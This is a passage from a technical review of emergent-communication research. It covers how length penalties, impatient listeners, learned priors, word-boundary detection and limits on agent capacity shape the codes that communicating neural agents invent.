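The impatient listener also made training more stable. Rita and colleagues measured stability by the mean squared deviation of each accuracy curve from a smoothed version of itself. This deviation was about 12 times smaller for LazImpa than for standard agents, and nearly as small with the impatient listener alone. The length penalty alone brought no such improvement.

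### Why a fixed penalty worked in 2019

From these results, Rita and colleagues conclude that a lazy speaker alone would not shorten messages. But Chaabouni and colleagues had already cut the frequency-weighted mean length from 29.40 to 7.22 symbols with an ordinary listener and a fixed penalty. The two findings are compatible because the studies' penalties behave differently when accuracy falls.

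The fixed penalty was 0.5 per symbol, five times the maximum of the later schedule, and it did not shrink when the listener made mistakes. A pair that lost accuracy by shortening its messages still faced the full penalty on every symbol if it went back to long ones. It either found a short code that worked or failed to communicate. This fits the slower convergence and the smaller number of successful runs in 2019, and the figure of 7.22 describes only the successful runs. The scheduled penalty shrank when accuracy fell, so a pair could always return to long messages, and it stayed accurate without removing the filler.

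The conclusion about lazy speakers therefore applies to penalties that relax when accuracy falls, and a short code does not strictly require an impatient listener. Such a listener seems to add reliability and to shorten the code further, with a frequency-weighted length of 3.78 instead of 7.22. The later study also used a larger listener and smaller training batches, which could explain part of that difference. Running both penalties in the same set-up would show how much of it they explain.

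### Early guesses in later systems

LazImpa's penalty is awkward to use with the Gumbel-Softmax method, because a count of symbols has no gradient. *ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), which trains an agent to follow instructions, uses a smooth substitute. At each position l in the message, it penalizes the divergence between the speaker's symbol probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on the end symbol. This penalty equals −ln P(end symbol at l), multiplied by a weight that rises with l. Before weighting, it is 0.69 if the end symbol has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The speaker therefore does better to make the end symbol likely, especially late in the message. *ETHER* keeps the impatient listener but has it pick the right picture from a set after each symbol. The main results concern how well the agent follows instructions,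 so they do not isolate the effect of this loss on message length.

*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applies early guessing to whole images. In this system, called CELEBI, the listener tries to reconstruct the speaker's picture after every symbol, a method called progressive decoding. The loss is

L = (1/C) · Σᵢ λⁱ · (squared error of the image reconstructed from the first i symbols)

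where C is the fixed length of every message. If λ is 1, all reconstructions count equally, as in LazImpa. Larger values give more weight to later ones, and a very large λ leaves only the final reconstruction. With ten symbols and λ = 1.5, the last reconstruction has about a third of the total weight, compared with a tenth when λ is 1. Useful length and reconstruction error both improved as λ rose to about 1.5 and got worse at higher values. Because the message length is fixed, the speaker cannot dilute early errors by adding symbols.

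CELEBI cannot shorten its messages either, so the researchers measured "useful length", the number of symbols after which the reconstruction error first falls below a threshold. If the error never fell below it, they recorded the full length. They tested the system on two sets of computer-generated pictures: Shapes3D, which shows coloured shapes in a room, and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm with an object. The test pictures combined attributes in ways that did not appear in training.

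| Training method | Useful length, Shapes3D | Topographic similarity, Shapes3D | Final error, Shapes3D | Useful length, MPI3D | Topographic similarity, MPI3D | Final error, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at the end only | 10.0 | 0.244 | 0.212 | 9.3 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Progressive decoding | 7.5 | 0.270 | 0.238 | 6.6 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| Final-state imitation | 10.0 | 0.283 | 0.176 | 9.7 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
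| Full system | 7.0 | 0.292 | 0.194 | 9.0 | 0.153 | 0.020 |

In final-state imitation, a new speaker replaces the old one and learns to send messages that let the existing listener reconstruct the same final image, but it does not have to copy the old messages. The full system also uses progressive decoding and a term that pushes messages for different pictures apart.

The MPI3D results are the better evidence that early guessing works, because useful length fell by 29% with no change in the final error. On Shapes3D, useful length fell by 25%, but the final error rose by 12%. The threshold there was 0.2, below the average final error of both methods, so the baseline's useful length of 10.0 may be due more to pictures whose error never fell to the threshold than to pictures that needed every symbol.

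Progressive decoding had less effect on compositional structure. It raised topographic similarity by 0.026 on Shapes3D and by only 0.004 on MPI3D, while final-state imitation raised it by 0.039 and 0.023. On MPI3D, the full system also lost most of the reduction in useful length. Moving information towards the start of a message does not by itself make each symbol stand for a separate attribute.

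Early guessing can also change word order. Zhang and colleagues taught agents artificial languages in which two word orders were equally common, then let them communicate for reward. All sentences had the same length, and one of the two nouns had a long modifying phrase. With an ordinary listener, speakers came to put the shorter noun phrase first. This kept both nouns close to the verb in verb-first languages, but moved one of them away from it in verb-final ones. With an impatient listener, speakers of both kinds of language favoured whichever order kept both nouns close to the verb, as human speakers tend to do.

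However, impatience made this task harder to learn, whereas it had made LazImpa's training smoother. Zhang and colleagues had to enlarge the networks and cut the learning rate during communication to a tenth of its earlier value. Even then, accuracy fell before it recovered. Agents built from GRUs, recurrent networks with more control over what they store, never communicated reliably with an impatient listener. So the stability that Rita and colleagues found may not carry over to other tasks and networks.

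### When asking takes a turn

All these experiments add a term to the loss to encourage early or brief communication. Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, instead made communication take up time that an agent could have spent moving. A speaker that can see the whole of a small maze guides a listener to a target. Each message is one symbol, either a null symbol or one of four others. If the listener arrives within 100 steps, both agents receive a reward, which starts at 1 and loses 1% of its value with each step.

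The main test was a maze with two junctions, where the shortest route takes nine steps. Kalinowska and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Did the pairs learn the task? | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Free message at every step | Yes | One per step |
| Fixed penalty for each non-null message | Few did so reliably | Fewer, when the pair succeeded |
| Penalty that rises in stages | Yes | Slightly fewer than with free messages |
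| Listener gives up a move to ask | Yes | Fewest |

The fixed and rising penalties both failed in ways that match the earlier experiments. With the fixed penalty, speakers sent few messages early in training, so most pairs had little chance to find a code. The rising penalty started at zero and normally increased when a pair reached a set success rate, between 92% and 97%. This let pairs learn a working code, but they rarely changed it afterwards, even as the penalty grew. LazImpa's scheduled penalty had a similar result with an ordinary listener, although the cause must be somewhat different, because a fall in accuracy did not cancel the rising penalty.

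When the listener had to give up a move to ask for a message, it learned to ask only when it needed to. A listener that could see a short distance ahead but had no memory needed two messages, one at each junction, and asked 2.06 times per episode on average. A listener that could see nothing needed guidance for all nine moves and asked 9.76 times. Listeners with both sight and memory needed only one message, but tended to ask at each junction, where they could use the answer at once.

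The timing of the penalty is a more likely explanation than its size for why this arrangement worked better. Each request delays the reward by one step and so reduces it by 1%, which is about the same as the smallest fixed penalty tested, 0.01 per message. But a fixed penalty applies to every message, including those sent before the listener has learned to use them. A delay takes away almost nothing until the listener can reach the target, because until then there is little reward to delay. The penalty therefore grows as the pair improves, much as LazImpa's does, but the designer does not set a schedule for it.

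The arrangement also lets the listener decide when to communicate. The listener can detect when it has reached a junction and lacks information, so it might have asked sparingly even under a different penalty for asking. The experiment does not separate this advantage from the effect of lost time. Pairs also learned to reach the target reliably in two other mazes, one with dead ends and one with four rooms, and again sent the fewest messages when asking took up a move. In some of these mazes, though, the listener took a slightly longer route than under the other arrangements.

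## The length penalty as an assumption about likely messages

Ueda and Taniguchi instead interpret the per-symbol length penalty as an assumption about which messages are likely. On this view, the objective of a game without a length penalty contains a hidden assumption that every possible message is equally likely. This favors long messages, because nearly all possible messages are long.

### The game as an autoencoder

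They reach this result by comparing the signalling game to a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a standard kind of network that learns compact codes for data. The encoder turns an input into a code, with some randomness, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the code. A VAE also has a prior, which is a probability distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. In the signalling game, the speaker is the encoder, the message is the code and the listener is the decoder, but the prior has no obvious counterpart.

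For each input x, a VAE maximises the average of log R(x|m), as the reconstruction game does, minus a second term:

β · KL(S(M|x) ‖ P(M))

S(M|x) is the speaker's distribution over messages for x, and P(M) is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the first departs from the second. A VAE sets the weight β to 1, while a beta-VAE allows other values. The divergence can be split into two familiar quantities:

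−KL = H(S(M|x)) + average of log P(m)

Besides accuracy, the objective rewards the speaker for varying its messages for the same input (the entropy H) and for choosing messages that are likely under the prior.

### Equal messages, unequal lengths

If the prior is uniform, log P(m) is the same for every message. Adding a constant to an objective does not change its gradient, so the ordinary objective trains the agents as if it included this term. Ueda and Taniguchi argue that, in this sense, the ordinary game already has a prior.

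Under a uniform prior over messages, long lengths are much more probable than short ones. If the alphabet A includes the end symbol, there are (|A| − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ messages of length k. The probability of length k is therefore proportional to (|A| − 1)ᵏ, or exp(γk), where γ = ln(|A| − 1). With a 40-symbol alphabet, γ is about 3.66, and each length is 39 times as likely as the one before. If messages can be at most 30 symbols long, 97% of them have that length.

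Subtracting a length penalty α|m| from the objective has the same effect on training as adding the log of a prior proportional to exp(−α|m|). Each extra symbol still multiplies the number of possible messages by |A| − 1, but the penalty also divides the probability of each message by exp(α). The total probability of length k is therefore proportional to exp((γ − α)k), where γ = log(|A| − 1), so longer lengths remain more likely as long as α is below γ.

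Above that point, and with no limit on length, the prior is the typing monkey from the 2019 study, which hits the end key with probability 1 − exp(γ − α) and each other key with probability exp(−α). With 40 keys and α = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, all keys are equally likely and the average message has 40 symbols. An average of two symbols requires α ≈ 4.36. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that a penalty meant to make the speaker lazy may simply pull it towards random typing.

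### Why a penalty of 0.5 was enough

The 2019 results do not fit a threshold at γ. Chaabouni and colleagues obtained the law of abbreviation with 40 symbols and α = 0.5, although that prior still makes each length about 24 times as likely as the length one symbol shorter. With 1,000 symbols, γ is 6.91, yet α = 1 produced a nearly optimal code.

The threshold depends on the entropy term. Without that term, two messages that the listener understands equally well differ in value only by α times the difference in their lengths. Any positive α therefore favours the shorter one, however many other messages share its length. If α is zero, the objective favours neither, so a uniform prior does not by itself lengthen messages.

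The result changes if the objective rewards the entropy of the whole message at full weight. Suppose a speaker with 40 symbols identifies each of 1,000 inputs by the first two symbols, which allow 39², or 1,521, combinations, and then adds filler drawn at random from the 39 ordinary symbols. The listener can ignore the filler, so accuracy stays perfect. Each filler symbol adds ln 39, or 3.66, to the entropy and α to the penalty, so the speaker breaks even when α equals γ. With α = 0.5, it gains 3.16 per filler symbol and does best to continue to the length limit, but with α = 4 it loses 0.34 per symbol and does best to add none.

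The usual exploration reward, as Ueda and Taniguchi write it, averages the entropy over the positions in a message instead of adding it up. The average cannot exceed ln 40, or 3.69, however long the message is. Chaabouni and colleagues gave their exploration reward a weight between 1 and 2. If it took this averaged form, 27 filler symbols could add at most 7.4 to the total reward, while a penalty of 0.5 per symbol would subtract 13.5. In that case, a penalty far below γ could still shorten messages.

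Ueda and Taniguchi acknowledge that the two entropy terms are not mathematically equal, but consider them similar enough in purpose for the comparison to hold. The difference matters a good deal for message length, because a uniform prior favours long messages only in combination with an entropy reward, and averaging limits how much that reward can contribute. The hidden prior therefore explains the 2019 messages less well than the formula for lengths suggests. It also applies equally to every input, so it does not explain why the most common inputs had the longest messages.

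Ueda and Taniguchi call their account an "additional interpretation" rather than a rebuttal of earlier explanations based on the agents' biases. They expect both the prior and those biases to play a part.

### The listener's language model

Under both priors described so far, all messages of the same length are equally likely, which is true of no human language. Ueda and Taniguchi replaced them with a language model inside the listener, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it:

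P(m) = P(m₁) · P(m₂ | m₁) · P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) · …

This model learns from the speaker's messages during the game. It fits best when it matches the speaker's average behaviour over all inputs.

The quantity −log P(m) is the message's surprisal, the sum of the surprisals of its symbols. With natural logarithms, a symbol that the model predicts with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. According to surprisal theory in psycholinguistics, words with higher surprisal take people more effort to process. The objective therefore trades off informativeness against the listener's effort. If the speaker sent the same message for every input, the listener could predict it perfectly but would learn nothing from it.

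The learned prior does not penalise length directly. If a filler symbol always appears in the same place, the listener learns to predict it and its surprisal falls to almost zero. Random filler keeps a high surprisal, but when β = 1 the entropy reward cancels it. When the language model fits the distribution of messages perfectly, the average divergence equals the mutual information between inputs and messages, which methods based on the variational information bottleneck also penalise.

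Common inputs can still get shorter messages. If each input has its own single message, a well-fitted model gives that message the same probability as the input. In the 1,000-input game, the message's surprisal is then 2.0 for the most common input and 8.9 for the rarest. If each symbol carries roughly the same surprisal, rarer inputs need more symbols. However, the objective does not require surprisal to be spread evenly, so a speaker could put it all into a few symbols and surround them with predictable ones.

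*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) compares penalties on length and on surprisal for a speaker that writes summaries. The paper predicts that a surprisal penalty will discourage telegraphic writing, because a short text that is dense with content or lacks function words is hard to predict. It measures surprisal with the listener's model because the speaker's model changes as it learns to write and could come to favour unnatural shortcuts.

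In Ueda and Taniguchi's game, the listener's model changes too, because it learns from the invented code. A message with low surprisal is predictable to that listener, but a person who has not learned the code may find it no easier to read. Havrylov and Titov tried a different kind of prior in their picture game, a model trained on human text. Ueda and Taniguchi report that the resulting codes were more compositional in a qualitative evaluation.

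### Word lengths without a length penalty

In an appendix, Ueda and Taniguchi tested the learned prior on the 2019 task, with the same 1,000 inputs, power law and 30-symbol limit. They used alphabets of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 symbols and 32 random seeds. Common inputs tended to get shorter messages, although the objective had no explicit length penalty. They reported smoothed curves of mean length without the randomization test from the earlier study, so the evidence shows the direction of the relation better than its strength.

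Messages were longer with larger alphabets. Ueda and Taniguchi attribute this to the start of training, when the speaker and the language model both resemble the typing monkey, whose messages lengthen as the alphabet grows. Because the learned prior does not directly penalize length, it may do little to shorten messages that start out long.

Giving the divergence term full weight too early can cause "posterior collapse", in which the speaker's messages stop depending on the input. This resembles the failures under large fixed length penalties. Ueda and Taniguchi therefore started the term's weight, β, far below 1 and raised it with an algorithm designed to keep the average reconstruction loss below 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.74 for the true input. They compare this schedule to the late penalty in LazImpa.

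In *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025) used the same objective to study listeners with a stack. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested structure. One listener chose at random how much to store and retrieve at each step, so it could process the same message differently each time. Such a listener had done surprisingly well on new inputs in earlier work, and it still tended to be the most accurate after the researchers added the surprisal term.

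The surprisal figures, however, showed a weakness with the random listener. As training made messages for familiar inputs more predictable to it, messages for new inputs became less predictable. With the other listeners, both kinds of message tended to become more predictable. Kato and colleagues excluded runs in which β never reached 0.95, so their results describe only pairs that coped with nearly the full length penalty.

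### Finding words in a string of symbols

Ueda and Taniguchi's main experiment concerned word boundaries. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that the next sound is harder to predict at the end of a word or morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) than in the middle of one. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* describes his first method, which counted how many different sounds could follow the first sound of a sentence, the first two sounds, and so on. It placed a boundary wherever the count was at least as high as the counts one sound earlier and one sound later.

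*On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages* (Ueda, 2023) illustrates the idea with the word "natural". After *nat*, the next letter may be *u* or *i*. After *natura*, it must be *l*. After *natural*, the next letter is hard to guess again.

The modern version, called Harris's articulation scheme, replaces the count with branching entropy, the entropy of the next character given a particular string before it. If *u* and *i* were equally likely after *nat*, the branching entropy would be 1 bit. If only *l* could follow *natura*, it would be 0. If eight letters were equally likely after *natural*, it would rise to 3 bits, marking a boundary. This method can find boundaries without using the meaning of the text.

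The method also divides random strings into segments, so finding segments in an emergent code does not show that the code has words. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme*, therefore used three indirect checks. If the segments are words, messages should contain more boundaries when inputs have more attributes, and the code should have more distinct segments when each attribute has more possible values. Topographic similarity should also be higher when the distance between messages is measured in segments rather than characters, because a word such as "apple" has a meaning and its individual letters do not.

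Codes trained with the ordinary objective had the statistical patterns that the method relies on. On average, the next character became easier to predict as the preceding string grew longer, while branching entropy rose and fell within individual strings. But the segments failed all three checks.

### Two of three checks

Ueda and Taniguchi repeated the test with 4,096 objects in five layouts. Identifying an object always takes 12 bits, but the layouts divide those bits among different numbers of attributes:

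| Attributes | Values per attribute | Bits per attribute | Attribute values in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 128 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 24 |

Ueda and Taniguchi trained GRU agents with three objectives, running each 16 times: the ordinary objective with an exploration reward, the VAE objective with a fixed length-penalty prior, and the VAE objective with the learned prior. Messages had up to 32 symbols from an alphabet of nine, including the end symbol.

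| Check | Ordinary objective | Fixed prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attributes, more boundaries | No | No | Yes |
| More values per attribute, more distinct segments | No | No | Yes |
| Higher topographic similarity for segments than for characters | No | No | No |

The fixed prior is a useful control because it had the same form of entropy reward as the learned prior, and its penalty of ln 9, or 2.20 per symbol, was above the threshold γ of 2.08. It failed where the learned prior succeeded, so the improvement probably came from the language model and not from the VAE objective in general.

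The second result is less secure than the first. It failed slightly when the researchers marked a boundary only where branching entropy rose by more than 0.5 bits. The check is also imperfect at one end of the range, because a code with exactly one segment per attribute value would have the same number of segments in the layouts with 6 and 12 attributes, which both have 24 values in total.

On the third check, the learned prior raised topographic similarity for both segments and characters, but more for characters. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect this is because segments vary in spelling. Suppose a code used both *abc* and *abd* for "red". The two differ in only one of three characters, but as segments they count as different words, so the segment score doesn't reflect their resemblance.

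Ueda and Taniguchi hypothesise that the segments are better because the two parts of the objective conflict. To reconstruct several independent attributes, the listener has to receive several unpredictable pieces of information, while the surprisal term favours predictable symbols everywhere else. Together, these pressures could produce a burst of surprise at the start of each segment, followed by predictable symbols. They acknowledge that this does not fully explain why the surprise comes in bursts instead of evenly.

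Later work raised doubts about Harris's method itself. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2026) tested it on artificial languages with known morphemes. The paper measured how closely each segment was tied to a single attribute and divided the result by the same measure for single characters. A ratio above 1 is meant to show that the segments are meaningful. The ratio averaged 4.9 for the language that joined its morphemes end to end but 0.5 for the one that interleaved them, although both were fully compositional. Random codes scored 3.4, probably because the measure was close to zero for single characters, which makes the ratio unreliable.

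Gilberti and colleagues also took 50 small sets of verb forms each from Spanish and Arabic. Using Harris's method or an alternative that merges frequent character pairs, they found meaningful segments in up to 76% of the Spanish sets but at most 8% of the Arabic ones. Arabic often inserts vowels between the consonants of a root, so a morpheme need not be an unbroken string. An emergent code that did the same could be perfectly regular and still fail the three checks.

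## How many bits and parameters a compositional code needs

Researchers can encourage a compositional code, in which each part of a message stands for a part of the meaning, by giving agents too few symbols, too little memory or too few parameters to name every object separately. This approach is more direct than penalizing length or surprisal, which does not require messages to have that structure.

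### Fewer symbols and less memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) restricted symbols and memory in the question game described in the first section. Each of the 64 objects had one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioning network could not see the object and had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. It asked two one-symbol questions, received a one-symbol answer to each, and then named both values. In every version, the two networks made no mistakes on the training objects, so the codes differed only in how well they handled new ones.

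| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Both values right, new objects | At least one value right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased after each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 answer symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a name for the object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant the red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. New objects had no agreed name.

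With 12 answer symbols, the questioner used its first question to indicate which two attributes it needed. The answerer then had to identify one of 16 combinations of values and had 144 possible pairs of replies. Because it had far more pairs than it needed, it didn't have to give each value its own symbol, and the same symbol meant different things in the two rounds.

Four answer symbols allow exactly 16 pairs of replies, and an answerer without memory cannot tell the first round from the second. In this version, each question symbol came to stand for one attribute, and each reply for one value of that attribute. For example, reply 1 meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape.

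Kottur and colleagues cut the number of answer symbols and erased the memory in the same step, so their results do not separate the two effects. The test was also small. The scores for getting both values right match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, or six tasks for each of 13 new objects.

### A trade-off between bits and storage

In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020) treat both restrictions as ways of limiting agent capacity. They point out that a compositional code can take more bits than a lookup code but less storage.

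Their example has five shapes and five colours. A lookup code, which gives each of the 25 combinations its own message, needs 5 bits, because 4 bits allow only 16 messages. A compositional code needs 3 bits for the shape and 3 for the colour, or 6 in total. But agents have to store 25 items for the lookup code and only 10 for the compositional one.

The compositional code needs the extra bit because it reserves whole bits for each attribute, and the 2.32 bits needed to choose among five values must be rounded up to 3. With four shapes and four colours, the compositional code and the lookup code would both need 4 bits. A narrow channel therefore does not favour a compositional code, and can even rule it out. The pressure towards a compositional code has to come from limited storage.

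The main experiment used six attributes, which Resnick and colleagues call concepts, with ten values each. That makes a million objects. Any unambiguous code needs at least 20 bits, because 19 bits allow only 524,288 messages and 20 bits allow 1,048,576. A fully compositional code needs 4 bits per concept, because 3 bits distinguish only eight values, so it needs 24 bits in total. A code can also be partly compositional, with a separate group of bits for each pair or trio of concepts:

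| How the code treats the six concepts | Bits | Items to store |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 6 × 4 = 24 | 60 |
| In three pairs | 3 × 7 = 21 | 300 |
| In two trios | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2,000 |
| All together | 20 | 1,000,000 |

Resnick and colleagues hypothesised that compositional codes emerge in a middle range of agent capacity. Agents with too few parameters would fail to learn even the rules of a compositional code. Agents with enough parameters to memorise every training example would do so and fail on new objects. The lower limit would grow with the number of rules and symbols in the code, and the upper limit with the number of training examples times the message length. The formulas for both limits contain an unknown constant, so the hypothesis does not predict where the limits lie.

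### Residual entropy

Resnick and colleagues trained an LSTM speaker and an LSTM listener together as a variational autoencoder, with a message of 19 to 25 binary symbols between them. They varied the networks' total size from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters, and trained each pairing of size and message length from ten random starts. They tested the agents on objects that combined two values never seen together in training.

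To measure compositionality, they divided the positions in the message among the concepts. They then calculated how uncertain each concept's value remained for someone who read only the positions assigned to it. Residual entropy is the average remaining uncertainty, as a share of the original uncertainty, under the best division:

re = min over divisions p of (1/N) · Σᵢ H(Cᵢ | z[pᵢ]) / H(Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of concepts, Cᵢ is the value of concept i, and z[pᵢ] is the part of the message assigned to that concept. The measure is 0 for a fully compositional code and 1 for a code in which the part assigned to each concept carries no information about it.

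Code A from the first section, where one symbol gives the colour and the other the shape, has a residual entropy of 0. In code B, the first symbol still gives the colour, but the second has opposite meanings for red and blue objects, so on its own it carries no information about the shape. Code B's residual entropy is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. This value reflects the regular half of the code, whereas code B's topographic similarity was negative.

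### Lower limits but no upper limit

No agents solved the task with 19 bits, as expected, and none solved it with 20. Resnick and colleagues attribute the failure at 20 bits to the difficulty of training, since a successful code would leave fewer than 5% of the messages unused.

With 24 bits, every network size except the smallest produced a perfectly compositional code in at least one of ten runs. Larger networks could also solve the task with too few bits for a fully compositional code, but the smallest successful networks could not. This supports the claim that compositional codes need less agent capacity than other codes.

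With at least 22 bits, networks with more than about 366,000 parameters handled new objects in nearly every run, but smaller ones sometimes failed. A second pair of networks with a different design had a similar size threshold but needed more than 22 bits, so the exact limits depend on the architecture. The success at 22 bits means that agents can handle new objects without a fully compositional code. They may have used a partly compositional one, such as the 21-bit code that groups concepts in pairs.

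The experiments did not show the upper limit on network size. Most of the largest networks generalised as well as the medium-sized ones. One exception, a model with 971,400 parameters and a 24-bit channel, reached a training accuracy of 1.0 but a validation accuracy of 0.0. It had memorised its training examples, and its code was not compositional. One run with 23 bits also overfitted. But other runs of the same size as the memorising model generalised, so a model of that size can memorise its training examples but is not likely to.

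Resnick and colleagues suggest that their networks may have been too small to store a full lookup table, or that training may favour compositional codes. A smaller version of the task, with four concepts and 10,000 objects, makes the first explanation less convincing. Again no upper limit appeared, with networks of up to 1.68 million parameters. By their rough estimate, the number of parameters needed for a lookup table grows with the message length times the number of objects, a product of 20 million for the main task but only 140,000 for the smaller one.

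Resnick and colleagues only hypothesised the upper limit, above which too much capacity leads to memorisation, but later work sometimes cites it as a finding. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) credits them with showing it and uses it to support its own choice of a narrow channel.

### Spare messages

Agents seem to need more messages than there are inputs, even when a compositional code would not need the extra messages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, trained GRU agents to reconstruct inputs with two to four attributes and up to 100 values per attribute. Two symbols from an alphabet of 100 are enough to name every combination of two 100-valued attributes, but no run succeeded with that channel. For tasks with at least 625 inputs, the narrowest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times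 as many messages as inputs, or about 2.6 extra bits. The 22-bit threshold in the earlier experiment gives a similar ratio, 4.2 messages per object.

Widening the channel further did not reduce accuracy on new combinations, which contradicts the lesson that Kottur and colleagues drew from their game. The number of inputs probably explains the difference, since Kottur's game had only 64 objects. Agents trained on 100 possible inputs got every new combination wrong, even when Chaabouni and colleagues made the networks smaller, whereas agents trained on 10,000 inputs generalised well even with larger networks. Mihai and colleagues saw a similar failure in their number game, where a speaker given a number absent from the training data typically reused the symbol for the highest number it had trained on.

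Accuracy on new combinations depends on the variety of inputs as well as their number. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs from larger and larger sets of combinations, so that each value appeared alongside a smaller share of the others. Accuracy was 92.7% when the sample covered every combination, 66.7% when it covered half and 22.8% when it covered a quarter.

Language-model agents also benefit from spare messages. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of gpt-5.4-mini invent a code for eight objects over 200 rounds, using only their record of earlier rounds. Coordination was fragile with eight messages, although an argument from information theory predicts that eight should work best because none are wasted. Agents with a private notebook were most reliable with 25 messages, reaching 87% accuracy in a game where guessing gives 25%.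 Agents that saw only the last 20 rounds did best with a moderate number of messages, and got worse when there were too many possible codes to keep track of.

The effect of memory on structure was less clear. With 27 messages, topographic similarity averaged 0.35 without a notebook and 0.00 with one. This would fit the success of Kottur's memoryless answerer, but each average comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely.

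A larger alphabet can still weaken the convention that agents share. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), ordinary speaker–listener agents used about 30 of 35 available symbols and 64 of 500, and their shared convention was weaker with 500. Research on language-like statistics nevertheless recommends large vocabularies.

### Matching the message to the concepts

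The code that emerges depends on more than bandwidth. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a single speaker with 625 possible messages developed a compositional code in 7 of 20 runs, while four speakers with separate channels and the same total bandwidth did so in all 20. Noise can also encourage compositional codes.

In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) kept the channel the same and changed the training. Their speaker has a codebook, a table of learned vectors that serve as words. In the first stage of training, it sees a set of objects that share one concept, such as being blue, and sends a single word. In the second, it describes whole objects with several words from the same codebook. The main test used objects with five attributes of ten values each, a codebook of 50 words and messages of five words. They also presented the same attributes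 as QR codes, where a small change in meaning alters much of the picture.

| Input | First stage included | Accuracy | Match between words and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attribute lists | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QR codes | No | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| QR codes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The last column shows how well words match concepts under the best one-to-one pairing. With QR codes, the agents did very well at the game using a code with almost no such pairing. Their messages for two objects that differed only in material, one ceramic and one leather, had no words in common.

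Carmeli and colleagues also varied the number of words per message. With the codebook, accuracy and compositionality both peaked when a message had exactly as many words as the description had concepts. A shorter message has to leave something out, and a longer one probably forces the speaker to add words for concepts that the object lacks. For recurrent speakers, which produce symbols one after another, accuracy generally kept rising with message length, while compositionality stayed level or fell. These speakers averaged 7.8 to 8 symbols per message when the limit was 8.

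A designer can use the peak only if they know how many concepts there are. Carmeli and colleagues knew the number in advance, and they also had to group the objects by concept for the first stage.

Shortening messages affects a pair of agents more when the two perceive the world differently. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) trained a speaker that heard a sound and a listener that had to pick the matching picture. In a second pair, both agents heard sounds. The agents could exchange several binary messages before the listener chose.

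| Bits per message | Best accuracy, sound to picture | Best accuracy, sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 87% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 1 | 34% | 36% |

Cutting messages from 50 bits to 5 reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points for the mixed pair and not at all for the sound-only pair. These are the best results at each length, not averages, so small differences, such as the sound-only pair's dip at 10 bits, may not be meaningful.

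Pitzer and Mihai then flipped individual bits in 10-bit messages. Flipping the last bit in the message for a heart reduced accuracy to chance, although that bit was normally off for the other classes too. They conclude that a bit's meaning depends on the pattern around it. However, the messages only had to identify a class, and a class such as "heart" has no obvious attributes that separate bits could encode.

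### New combinations and new listeners

Researchers often want compositional codes because they expect them to work for new combinations of attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this expectation with topographic similarity and two new measures. The more useful new measure, positional disentanglement, starts with the mutual information between each message position and each attribute. For each position, it subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides by the position's entropy, then averages the results over positions. A score of 1 means that each position carries information about only one attribute.

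Compositionality did not predict generalization. Only 4 of 141 settings had a significant correlation between accuracy on new combinations and any of the three measures of compositionality, and chance alone could produce about that many. Most settings had at most ten runs, so only a correlation of around 0.8 or more would have been significant. Better evidence comes from a setting with many more runs, where codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

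Codes with high positional disentanglement usually generalized well, though the reverse did not hold. Across all settings, 90% of codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5 allowed more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. Only 11% of codes with topographic similarity above 0.5 did, so a high score on this more common measure does not guarantee generalization.

Agents can generalise without a fully compositional code. In one example, they used three symbols to encode two attributes. The listener could identify the first attribute from the third symbol alone 89% of the time, and the second attribute from the second symbol alone 68% of the time. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguity in both.

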